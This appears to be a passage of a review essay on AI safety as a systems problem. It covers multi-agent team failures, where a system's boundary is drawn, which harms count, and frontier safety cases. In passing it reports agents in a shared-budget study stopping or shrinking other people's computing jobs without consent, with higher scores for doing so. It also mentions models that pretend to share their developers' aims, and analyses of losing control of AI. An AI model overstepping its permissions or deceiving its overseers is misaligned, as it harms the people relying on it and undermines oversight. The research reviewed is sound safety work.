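Companies increasingly give work to teams of AI agents, but developers mostly test models one at a time. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that behaves safely alone also behaves safely in a team. They gave the same jobs to one agent and to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a comparison ran on the same model.

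One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost across all 100 to at least $1,445. No program could meet both goals, and the researchers wanted to see which one the agents would sacrifice.

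Teams of agents running Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models, caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did, which means they missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. The order was different for a second job, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted either result by testing single agents, or predicted one from the other.

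The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the whole program less often than single agents did. If they noticed that it would miss sick patients, they were less likely to fix the problem, because it was outside their assigned part. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference was 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Runs in which an agent tested the program may have differed in other ways too, so the adjustment doesn't prove that these behaviours caused the gap. In the news task, they consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

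Group chat, having agents review each other's work, telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety, and other obvious remedies were unreliable. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's code. A similar combination worked best on a third task, writing consulting proposals, although the gap there was clear mainly with an older model.

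The study covers only Claude models and uses the single agent's choice as the standard. A higher safety score in the sepsis task also meant a higher bill, so a hospital with a fixed budget might not consider that choice ideal. But the hospital would want to decide for itself how to balance safety against cost, rather than have the balance change because the programming was split among nine agents.

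### AI agents that work for different people

The agents in those teams shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each work for a different person but draw on the same resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers who share a computing budget, programmers who share a queue for adding code before a deadline, patients who urgently need appointments at a full clinic, and groups who order food or book a trip together. In each scenario, they compared one agent that served everybody with a team of agents, one per person, that could message each other.

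| Outcome | Opus 5: one agent for all | Opus 5: one each | Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, one person made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A single agent acting for everybody honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

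The causes varied by task. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. At the clinic, some failures were not caused by poor communication. For 80% of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed in the harder scenarios, at least one agent had by the end learned every fact that made the case urgent, but the patient still had no appointment in time. With group orders, an agent nearly always sent the message about the request, but the agent that placed the order could see it when ordering only 47–67% of the time. In the other cases, the agent ordered first and would have seen the message afterwards.

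No single remedy worked everywhere. A team lead helped with the computing budget, but letting only a lead place the group order did little better than running the scenario again. A software rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for a plain rerun. At the clinic, stricter booking instructions took Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the single agent. So separate agents need not do worse than a single agent, but somebody has to find out what goes wrong in each setting. In a clinic, that could be the owner of the booking system. When agents from different companies interact on the open internet, nobody may have the authority to set a rule.

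Agents can also do badly because they are too similar. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between two services, one of which could complete six jobs and the other two. To finish all eight jobs, a group had to divide its agents between the services. When every agent in a group saw the same number, all nine picked the larger service in 17 of one model's 24 groups and completed six jobs. The other seven groups did worse. When the agents in each group saw different numbers, nine groups completed all eight jobs.

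### Comparison with cars and social media

These mechanisms all predate AI. Cars led shops and housing to spread out along the roads, which made them harder to reach for people who couldn't drive. Social media companies rank posts by how people react to them, so people learn to write posts that get reactions. A survey also titled *Performative Prediction* (2023) begins with results from the 1950s by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon on public forecasts that people react to.

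Kroll and colleagues reject the belief that AI is so new that its developers must reinvent safety. They recall that the American car industry blamed crashes on reckless drivers until Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) drew attention to the rest of the system. They also describe how Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX and argued to regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. The subsystem worked differently in the 737 MAX, Boeing didn't tell pilots about key differences, and fatal accidents followed. A hospital that adopts a model because it worked well in another hospital relies on the same kind of argument.

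Wisakanto and colleagues put more weight on the differences between AI and older technologies. Part of their case is about generality, speed and scale, and how far these set AI apart depends on the older technology it is compared with. A carmaker that redesigns a brake has traditionally had to wait years for new cars to replace old ones, while an AI developer can change a model for every user overnight. Social media companies could already change a feed that quickly for billions of people. Generality separates AI from both. A feed ranks posts, while one language model may draft contracts, write software and advise patients in the same minute. Its designers can't study every setting in advance, and a single flaw in the model can appear in all of them.

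Engineers can list the ways a power grid might fail, but an AI system may find ways to reach its goal that its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare this to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. The shared computing budget provided a mild example. Agents from some model families stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent four to seven times per run, though Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so an evaluator who looked only at the total score would have preferred them.

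Employees have always found unexpected ways to meet targets, and safety engineers already include people in their diagrams. Engineers now need to treat software the same way, even though it may have to work alongside agents that did not exist when they did the analysis.

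## Choosing where to draw the boundary

The harm an AI system does after its release depends partly on things around it, such as a clinic's booking rules, police officers' time and other companies' agents. No analysis can include everything, so analysts need a rule for where to stop. Their definition of an "AI system" already decides part of the boundary.

### What counts as an AI system

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI system as "a machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its environment. This definition puts people outside the system. A doctor who reads a sepsis alert is part of the environment, and what the doctor does next can affect the system only as new input.

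For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and examined more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They traced most of the definitions in regulations and standards back to a few sources, chiefly the OECD. They also propose a boundary between model and system. For today's neural networks, the model is the trained parameters and architecture, and the system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

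That inner line can decide who is responsible. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It held them at fault rather than the underlying model, because components of the app had drawn out the behaviour. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, drew a similar line when regulators argued that its system violated people's privacy. It replied that its algorithm was separate from its database of facial data, and therefore neutral. Clearview kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, which Sun and colleagues attribute mainly to differences in privacy law. The defence is weak for a hazard analysis, because identifying somebody in a photograph takes both the algorithm and the database.

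Kroll and colleagues draw a much wider boundary. Their definition includes cultural beliefs and political and economic forces as well as the organisations involved. They would include as much of a system's development, operation and management as an analyst needs to assess how it could lead to a defined loss. This is a good way to start, because the analyst begins with the harm and works outward. It is less helpful for deciding where to stop, since an analyst can trace almost any loss back to the economy.

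Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, criticised the first International AI Safety Report for defining an AI system too narrowly. The report's glossary defined a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters. Dobbe, who helped to develop PHASE, regards this as only the technical part of an AI system. People who accept the definition will look for remedies in the model, the filter and the interface, and may overlook bans, working procedures and training. Dobbe also objected that the report defined safety as avoiding harmful outputs, which makes safety sound like a property of the model rather than of the whole system.

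The *International AI Safety Report 2026* kept the narrow definition of a system as a combination of models and "other components, such as a chat interface", but its definition of safety no longer mentions outputs. A safe system is now one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". This wording covers two of the report's three categories of risk but leaves out systemic risks, which arise when AI changes how people behave or how organisations work. Read literally, it means Chicago's gunshot detector would count as safe if it worked as intended and nobody misused it, even though the police took longer to answer emergency calls.

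The 2026 report discusses such harms in chapters on jobs and human autonomy, and its glossary has an entry for STPA. Dobbe's criticism of the definition of a system still applies, but the report covers more than its definitions do.

An analysis can be broad even when its definition of an AI system is narrow. Rismani and colleagues use the OECD's narrow definition, but their system boundaries include doctors, data teams and a hospital's database manager. They can do this because they choose the boundary separately for each analysis.

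### Rules for drawing the line

The narrowest option is to analyse the model alone. This is convenient because a developer can run the same tests on every new version and compare the results. But it is hard to know which results are good enough. Dobbe argues that safety goals make sense only for the wider system, and that engineers must derive the model's requirements from them. For example, a hospital can't decide how many bleeds its model may miss until it knows what the radiologist will do with the scans the model marks as clear.

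Khlaaf would first state the conditions in which the system is meant to work, its *operational design domain*. The idea comes from automated driving. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city or a storm, so its makers specify the roads and the weather. For AI systems in general, Khlaaf proposes five categories:

- **Application:** the field of use, such as law, journalism or human health.
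- **Users and agents:** the people who use the system, those whose data it learned from and those it makes judgements about. If a human reviews its work, the analyst also states what that person is there to do.
- **Vector:** the route by which harm could arise, such as a sensor, the training data or the interface.
- **Protected characteristics:** age, disability, race and other traits of groups that AI systems have disproportionately harmed.
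- **Assets:** the data, computing power, money and other resources that an organisation needs to protect.

Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model without a statement of what it will be used for, because it has too many applications and each brings its own risks. Aviation regulators certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle for every use. A company that puts one model into a law firm and a pharmacy would therefore need two assessments, since an invented fact could lose a client's case at the law firm or poison a patient at the pharmacy. Dobbe goes further, calling "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggesting that many safety-critical jobs need simpler models.

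Developers have to decide whether to release a general-purpose model before they know every way it will be used. Even without a full operational design domain, they can test for some dangers, such as the model's ability to help somebody build a weapon. These tests don't show that the model is safe for a particular setting, such as a pharmacy.

An operational design domain also has to match how people use the system. Tesla's manual restricted Autopilot's steering to certain roads, but the car let drivers use it on others. None of Khlaaf's five categories covers how often or for how long somebody uses a system. A chatbot used every day for two years could stay within its stated domain and still do chronic harm. Khlaaf encourages organisations to add their own categories, and exposure would be a sensible one.

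PHASE draws boundaries around the work of developing and using a model, where someone can exercise control, rather than around the model itself. Rismani and colleagues placed these boundaries partly based on what the people involved said they could control.

The researchers found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary for the image generators because they couldn't tell whether anybody could control a given hazard within it. They narrowed it to making and sharing one particular output, such as a storyboard. Within that boundary, the artist controls the prompt, filters can block the image, and somebody decides whether to publish it, so there are three places to stop a false or harmful picture.

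This rule keeps an analysis practical, but it can leave out harms that nobody controls yet, which may be the ones that most need a controller. It also depends on honest answers. A team that wants to avoid responsibility for something has a reason to tell the analyst that it has no control over it.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* instead draws the boundary around one AI developer, so an analyst can address each requirement to somebody in the company. The study treats society as a separate, higher-level system that the developer's outputs affect. If somebody steals a model, the company loses intellectual property, while society may face the uncontrolled spread of the model's capabilities. The researchers kept the two levels separate because combining them would make the analysis "too diffuse to generate actionable requirements". The drawback is that the listed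 losses are those that matter to the developer's stakeholders.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) asks for a written description of the *system-in-context*, meaning the system and its operating environment, and a safety argument that states its assumptions. It doesn't prescribe a boundary. The person who approves the system has to show that they understand the description, for example by predicting how moving the boundary would affect the safety argument. That person also lists what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. Reviewers should be suspicious of an argument that works "only by narrowing the system boundary".

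Four researchers tried this over 12 weeks on RobotCorp, an imaginary company that makes robots that work alongside people. Its chief executive wants an AI agent to write the robots' software. The researchers could not make a convincing safety argument for the plan as they first framed it. They were able to make one after widening the system to include the company's software development process, the way it learns from experience and the robots' surroundings, because this gave them more places to add controls.

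This is a useful counterexample to the idea that a wider boundary always makes an analysis harder, but it is only one invented case. The researchers also changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to approve the agent to whether to invest in more controls and evidence. Some of the improvement must have come from asking this easier question.

### A chat assistant at four boundaries

Suppose a company offers a chat assistant, and many people ask it for personal advice. An analyst could draw the boundary around the model, the finished product, the product together with one user over several months, or many users and the institutions around them. For each boundary, the table gives one hypothetical hazard that first becomes visible there.

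| Boundary | Hazard | Who could act | Feedback they would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model supports whoever is telling the story | The team that trains it | Its answers to one quarrel told from both sides |
| Product | A user in crisis does not see the advice to get help | The app's designers | What users see on their own screens |
| Product and one user over months | The user makes major decisions without a second opinion | The user, their friends and the developer | Whom the user talks to between conversations |
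| Many users and institutions | People whom the assistant can't help have nowhere else to go | The council and others who fund advice services | Demand for those services, and who is still using them |

An analysis that draws the boundary around the model alone can cover the model's tendency to agree with whoever is asking. For example, testers could give the model two sisters' accounts of a disagreement about who should look after their father, each in a separate conversation. If it tells both sisters that the other is being selfish, it probably has this tendency. The training team can find and reduce the tendency without knowing anything about the people who will use the assistant. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists methods for measuring and preventing such agreement among the priorities for protecting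 users' mental health.

**The product.** Suppose the model answers a desperate user well, responding to what they wrote and ending by urging them to ring a crisis line, with its number. On a phone, the app shortens long answers and puts the rest behind a "read more" button, so the user never sees the number. The model has passed its test and the button works as designed, so somebody has to try the whole app on a phone to find the problem. The designers could then put urgent advice at the top.

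**The product and one user over months.** The older sister begins consulting the assistant before every family conversation and gradually stops talking things over with her husband. Each piece of advice may be reasonable. The hazard is that if the assistant gives her bad advice about selling their father's house, nobody else will hear it in time to object. Her chat history won't show whether she has spoken to her husband, so the company would have to ask her, with her consent. The developer can make the assistant suggest a second opinion, but whether to get one is her decision. For harms at this boundary, Bengio and colleagues recommend real-world trials with a cautious, gradual release, as for a new medicine.

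Some harms are visible only when the system boundary includes many users and the institutions around them. Suppose 200 people a month use a town's free counselling service. An AI assistant becomes popular, and 150 of them switch to it and are satisfied. The council sees that demand has fallen by three-quarters and closes the service. The other 50 lose their counsellor, and some of them may never have opened the app. A study that followed the assistant's users for ten years would miss these people because they aren't users. The developer can't reopen the service, but the council could have kept a smaller one if it had asked who was still coming and why.

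Each wider boundary reveals a hazard that the narrower ones hide, but also makes details easier to overlook. A diagram that contains a council, several charities and thousands of users is unlikely to include the "read more" button. The loss-of-control study made the same trade-off within one company, grouping many safeguards together because a full diagram would have been too dense to use.

### Endless analysis and shared responsibility

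The main objection to wide boundaries is that they have no natural stopping point. The council closed the counselling service because its budget was tight, its budget depends on national tax policy, and tax policy depends on elections. An analyst could spend years tracing these causes and produce a report that spreads responsibility over so many people that none of them feels obliged to act. A developer who receives a hundred pages on local government finance may stop reading before the part about the button.

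This is a good argument against putting everything into one analysis, but narrow analyses can leave hazards that nobody takes responsibility for. In the accounts of the Minab strike, some of Maven's users expected the software to flag outdated intelligence, while its supplier said this was not its job. Dobbe makes a related criticism of the 2025 safety report's discussion of users who cause harm unintentionally, arguing that developers who can foresee a malfunction should not rely on untrained users to notice it and prevent the harm.

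Analysts can meet much of the objection by linking several small analyses, each with an owner who can finish it. In PHASE, the boundaries share control actions and feedback, so an analyst can follow a hazard from data collection to a death on the ward. For the chat assistant, the designers' remedy is to show a crisis line's number more prominently, which works only if somebody answers the phone. The designers can't ensure this, but they can tell the charity that runs the line to expect more calls, and the charity can tell them when it has no more capacity.

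An analysis that is sound within its own boundary can be of little use outside it, so analyses need to be linked with care. Barrett and colleagues wanted RobotCorp to reuse a safety argument that Google DeepMind had published for one of its models. That argument concerned use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight. It also dealt only with severe harm, which the researchers took to mean more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from the agent's code below $10 million. AI developers do not currently provide safety arguments that their customers can build on, and Barrett and colleagues recommend that they do.

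Analysts should also write down what they assume about the world outside the boundary, in a form that somebody could find to be false. "Users are responsible for their own decisions" would not do, because no observation could count against it. The assistant's developer could write:

> We assume that most people who use the assistant every week also discuss major decisions with someone they know. The research team will survey these users every six months. If more than one in five say they do not, we will reopen the analysis.

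The figures are only examples, but the entry names a team, a check and a point at which the developer has to act. Outsiders who can't check an assumption can ask for the evidence. The loss-of-control study does this with every safeguard whose existence or effectiveness its researchers could not verify.

When the developer reopens the analysis, it may need to move the system boundary as well as add a safeguard. If the survey shows that many users have nobody else to ask, the developer can no longer assume that friends and family, outside the system, will act as a check. It has to either include them in the control diagram and work out how the assistant affects those relationships, or stop relying on them.

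Some gaps will remain that no one is responsible for addressing. The developer can note that the assistant may draw people away from counselling services, but it has no authority over those services, and the council may not know that it needs its own analysis. A regulator or health authority could take responsibility for the gap if someone reports it.

The method also fails for assumptions that nobody thought to write down. The assistant's developer might never think to record that a town will keep its counselling service, for example. Comparison with another field can reveal such gaps. When Barrett and colleagues compared their argument for RobotCorp with official British guidance on employees who betray their organisations, they noticed that they had not considered whether the AI might influence the staff. The assistant's developer could similarly ask a few counsellors to read its list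 of assumptions and say what is missing.

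## Which harms a safety analysis should cover

Analysts who agree on a system's boundary can still disagree about which of its effects count as losses. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to flag claims that look fraudulent, and stops payment while staff check them. The agency handles 50,000 claims a year and wrongly stops payment on 1,000 of them. Foreign-born claimants file 10,000 of the claims, and 600 of these are wrongly stopped, a rate of 6%, compared with 1% for everyone else.

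Suppose a man talks to a companion chatbot every evening. After a year he spends four hours a night with it, has given up his choir and sleeps badly whenever the service is down, even though none of the chatbot's messages was abusive.

Most people would call both of these harms, but safety researchers disagree about whether either belongs in a safety analysis. The answer affects who has to look for the harm and who can delay a release because of it.

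### Psychological harm but not systemic harm

Safety engineers have traditionally dealt with physical harm to people and property and, more recently, to the environment. In *AI Safety*, Habli and McDermid (2024) asked whether engineers could realistically take on the less tangible harms of AI as well. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), by a larger University of York group that included both of them, proposes adding psychological harm but leaving out *systemic harm*, which affects whole communities or social structures. Its examples of systemic harm include algorithmic discrimination, misinformation and the erosion of democratic norms.

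Their main reason is that systemic harm is hard to assess in practice. A safety engineer has to identify a risk, analyse its likelihood and severity, and evaluate whether it is acceptable. Each step is difficult for systemic harm because it is often slow and indirect, depends on politics and culture, and doesn't show up in tests of a model's outputs. If fewer people vote ten years after a chatbot's release, no engineer can say how much of the decline the chatbot caused.

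They also worry about overloading the discipline. They cite the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compares AI safety with the US agency that protects workers from physical harm and asks readers to imagine that agency also having to prevent discrimination at work.

Psychological harm seems more manageable to Fearnley and colleagues, because psychologists already have ways to measure distress and lawmakers have a precedent in social media regulation. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, for example, defines harm as "physical or psychological". Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, which includes anything from brief frustration to serious illness. They set the threshold low because a higher one, such as a medical diagnosis, would miss much of the distress users experience. A chatbot that sometimes annoys users can still be safe, since a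 safe system only has to keep the risk of harm acceptable.

An AI system can harm people other than the person talking to it. For example, Dora is an automated assistant that phones patients for Britain's National Health Service. If Dora takes all the easy consultations, clinicians see only the difficult ones and may burn out sooner. Burnt-out clinicians make more mistakes, so this psychological harm can lead to physical harm to patients.

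To fit psychological harm into a risk assessment, they suggest a *bow-tie diagram*, which has an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Their illustration concerns a chatbot that produces toxic text. From left to right, it includes:

- **Cause:** the developers do not monitor the system enough.
- **Preventive control:** testers try harder to provoke toxic text before release.
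- **Event:** the chatbot produces toxic text.
- **Reactive control:** the company limits how much each person can use the chatbot.
- **Consequence:** the user suffers minor or major psychological harm.

A fuller diagram would add the conditions that could weaken each control. The method suits an abusive message, which arrives at a particular moment, but not the case of the man with the companion, which has no event to put in the middle of the diagram. An analyst could put a state there instead, such as "the user has nobody else to talk to", and work outward from that.

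The definition has a similar gap. If the man enjoys his evenings, he isn't suffering, though he may have lost a good deal. Fearnley and colleagues seem to want to cover such losses, because they list "cognitive atrophy" among the harms to assess, and people can lose a mental skill without feeling distress. *Affective AI Safety* calls for dedicated frameworks for emotional harms that cover cumulative effects and changes to people's relationships and identity.

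Under the York proposal, each payment the benefits agency wrongly stops counts as a harm, because a family that loses its income for two months suffers distress and perhaps hunger. Oddly, the discrimination does not count as a harm. If the agency spread the same 1,000 errors evenly, 2% of every group would lose their payments and the total distress would be about the same.

Fearnley and colleagues would leave the discrimination to *ethical AI*, which in their scheme covers social, moral, cultural, political and economic harms as well as the physical and psychological harms that concern *safe AI*. On their account, an ethical system has to be safe but a safe system can still be unethical. That makes ethical systems a subset of safe ones, although they suggest thinking of it the other way round.

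The distinction is useful. Its proponents argue that mixing the two makes it harder to choose measures of safety and to see trade-offs. For instance, halving the number of checks might halve the distress but leave foreign-born claimants six times as likely as others to lose their payments, and an agency with a single combined score could miss that disparity.

### Concept creep

*Concept creep* is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for how ideas about harm widen over time. In the 1970s, researchers used "bullying" to mean repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a weaker one. The term later widened *horizontally* to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work, and *vertically* to milder ones, such as a single unintended slight.

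Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the same has happened to "safety". They start from a common definition in safety engineering, freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. Horizontal creep has added systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertical creep everyday emotional wellbeing. On their account, the benefits agency's discrimination is a new kind of harm, while the man's dependence is a milder form of one already covered.

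They don't say whether the change is good or bad overall. Among the gains, engineers who consider more kinds of harm may notice how one leads to another, and developers have to state which harms they have dealt with and for whom. But researchers now disagree about what the field is for. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that "safety" had come to include "pretty much all values under the sun". A vague word also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for addressing a harm, and it can help companies with *safetywashing*, which means presenting a model's greater general ability as progress on safety.

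*Risk of What?* counts burnout among the psychological harms that engineers should add. *Concept Creep*, published later the same year with two of the same authors, places burnout within the traditional definition of safety. How far the concept has expanded depends on the definition used as the starting point, and the traditional definition is evidently less settled than either argument requires.

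Fearnley and Habli also mention that safety engineers already consider some vulnerable groups separately, as in safety standards for children's toys. The benefits agency could do the same by requiring an acceptable rate of wrongful stops in every group, which would expose the 6% at once. An engineer can calculate that rate from the agency's records without a theory of injustice. It is much harder to find out whether immigrants in the area stop claiming benefits they need, or lose trust in the government.

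"Systemic harm" includes both harms that engineers can measure and harms that they can't, and York's practical objection is strong only against those they can't. Fearnley and colleagues count racial bias in access to healthcare as systemic, but the study of the American care model described earlier measured that bias to a tenth of a percentage point.

### The case for counting social harms

Kroll and colleagues include lost jobs, lost social services, surveillance and insults to people's dignity among the harms of AI systems. They would count the agency's discrimination as a safety problem, and one of their examples shows why discrimination and safety are hard to separate. Most pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate oxygen in the blood, are far less accurate on darker skin. Earlier studies had judged the error acceptable, and the US Food and Drug Administration did not issue a formal alert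 until 2021. A patient whose low oxygen goes unnoticed suffers physical harm, so the device is a safety problem by any definition. But patients with darker skin are in more danger because the device is less accurate for them, and York would assign that disparity to ethics.

Kroll and colleagues also observe that nobody talks about "responsible civil engineering" or "trustworthy medicine". Those professions have rules and institutions that make responsible practice normal, so they don't need a separate label for it. This is a reason not to divide safe AI from ethical AI, although medicine does have ethics committees separate from the people who check its equipment.

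In PHASE, Rismani and colleagues define a loss as what happens when somebody disregards or violates a stakeholder's value, so they include a class for sociotechnical losses. For the artificial pancreas, they listed the patient's comfort and autonomy as well as the patient's life. The benefits agency's loss could be "eligible people go without money because of where they were born". Its hazards could include the model's opacity, which *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* treats as a system hazard because it affects several groups at once. Opacity would prevent a claimant from contesting the decision and a caseworker from explaining it.

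This is a good answer to York's claim that existing methods are inadequate. An analyst using STPA has to identify a loss, a hazard and a controller, but doesn't have to estimate a probability. For example, if a manager can change the model's threshold for stopping payments, the analyst can ask when that threshold would be unsafe, without forecasting its effect on society.

York's supporters could reply that finding a hazard is only the first of the engineer's three tasks. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and STPA doesn't settle that. Rismani and colleagues concede that people agree a plane shouldn't crash but have no such agreement about AI's harms. They listed loss of creativity as one of the losses for image generators, and a team could disagree at length about how much creativity artists may lose before a product becomes unsafe.

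For such losses, Rismani and colleagues recommend starting from published lists of harms, the rules of the industry concerned and consultation with the people affected. The benefits agency can take a standard from discrimination law, but no law limits how many evenings a man may spend with a chatbot. Discrimination is therefore easier to assess against an existing limit than the psychological harm York would include.

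Environmental harm is also an awkward precedent for York. Pollution can be slow and indirect, and its effects depend on politics, but Fearnley and colleagues accept it as a safety matter and praise how engineers worked with specialists to include it. Engineers can at least measure a chimney's emissions, and the nearest equivalent for discrimination is the error rate in each group.

As for overload, Kroll and colleagues don't want software engineers or other technical experts to decide alone what society should accept. They want people who study organisations and social systems to share the work.

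### A field that covers every harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose the widest definition, under which research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI. This includes work on both the benefits agency and the companion. They reject the narrower views that the field covers only catastrophes from future systems and that it is a branch of safety engineering.

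They judge a definition by whether it explains what the field's research has in common and whether it helps to reduce harm. On the first test, they point out that a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. A definition that put one in "ethics" and the other in "safety" would hide this shared cause. On the second, they argue that a research community that ranked projects only by how much harm each is likely to prevent would do better than one that excluded some projects from the start.

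The second argument assumes that the community can estimate how much harm each project would prevent. York doubts that it can do this for slow social harms. A community with a wide remit and poor estimates might spend its money on whatever is easiest to count.

Their definition also applies to a field of research, which can cover more harms than any single hazard analysis could. An engineer could accept the definition and still leave discrimination out of a particular risk assessment, as long as someone else in the field was working on it.

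Even under this definition, Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude work whose main aim is something other than reducing harm, such as making power legitimate or securing justice for people already harmed. The agency would deal with the safety problem by repairing its model, but a claimant's request for an explanation and nine weeks' back pay would fall outside safety work.

### Catastrophic risk

People who agree about social harms still disagree about catastrophes. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about AI as a disaster in itself or about hypothetical future inventions, especially when those questions draw attention away from how risk arises in real systems. They think the people who worry most about such disasters have ignored the lessons of safety science.

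*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* covers losses as large as human extinction. STAMP already traces accidents to inadequate control, so losing control of an AI is an ordinary subject for the method.

The paper describes two ways to classify a loss of control over an AI system. Most writers treat it as a hazardous state, which may or may not lead to deaths. Some treat it as a harm in its own right, because losing control over something their lives depend on hurts people. The choice matters most when control is lost slowly and everyone stays comfortable, because an analyst who lists only deaths and injuries would find nothing wrong.

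*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* partly answers Kroll and colleagues' objection. It studies a real company whose AI agents write its code. Two of its three methods needed little adaptation. The third, FRAM, assumes that technology behaves much the same way each time, and the researchers had to drop that assumption for AI agents. The problems they found lay in the organisation, or between its staff and the agents, and testing the model alone would not have revealed them. Kroll and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis.

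The disagreement is sharper over systems that nobody has built. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization* sets aside the question of whether anyone should train more capable systems. An analyst who takes the system's existence as given can't recommend against building it, which may be the safest option.

York's criteria conflict on whether a safety analysis should cover extinction. Extinction is physical harm, so it falls within York's definition of safety. But a forecast of extinction is speculative, long-term and dependent on politics, which are York's reasons for excluding systemic harm. If those reasons justify excluding discrimination, York needs to explain why they don't justify excluding extinction.

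Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that a broad safety field would neglect catastrophes. They say that work on catastrophes would keep its priority if it prevented more harm than other work, but not automatically. They suspect it wouldn't prevent more harm, though they don't argue for this in detail.

Catastrophes do not seem to dominate current research. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that only 28 of 2,182 AI safety papers, or 1.3%, addressed catastrophic risk. Much of the research concerned what models do, such as producing a forbidden answer. But a count of papers doesn't measure influence over governments or funders, so Kroll and colleagues could still be right about where attention goes.

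### What frontier safety cases leave out

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Developers of the most advanced, or *frontier*, models have begun to adopt safety cases, mostly for catastrophic risks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* examines how they choose which hazards to include. One influential proposal covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. This excludes much of the harm a sycophantic model might do, such as reinforcing a user's prejudices or worsening their mental health.

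A threshold like this confuses hazard with severity. A model with the wrong goal is in a hazardous state whether the result is one ruined friendship or a thousand deaths. Severity should determine how much effort the developer spends on the hazard, but an analyst can't judge severity before identifying the hazard. The paper also raises the question of who should decide which hazards count, which any regulator reviewing safety cases will have to answer.

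Leaving a hazard out can also hide the harm a remedy causes. In one of the paper's examples, a developer trains a model on human ratings of its answers to stop it from helping people make weapons. This makes dangerous answers less likely but may make the model more sycophantic, and the developer may choose to accept that. A safety case that covers only catastrophes includes the benefit but omits the added sycophancy, which may harm people such as the man with the companion. The paper's own sample safety case has the same gap, since its two hazards are weapons and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

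Catastrophes cause a different problem in calculating risk. According to the paper, the severity of human extinction appears to be infinite. If so, multiplying it by even a one-in-a-trillion chance gives an infinite risk, and no safeguard reduces that risk unless it eliminates the chance entirely. The paper suggests using the British rule that risk should be *as low as reasonably practicable*. Under this rule, a developer keeps adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

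The rule doesn't help if the severity is infinite, because no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite gain. A finite figure lets the developer compare safeguards. For example, if extinction means eight billion deaths, a one-in-a-million chance of it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a safeguard that halves the chance prevents 4,000 of them. Counting future generations would make these numbers much larger, but the developer could still make the comparison.

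### Who is responsible if safety engineers are not

Albergotti's comparison with the workplace safety agency works because another US agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, deals with discrimination at work, so workers are still protected if the safety agency doesn't cover it. Anyone who wants to leave a harm out of AI safety should be able to name another body that deals with that harm.

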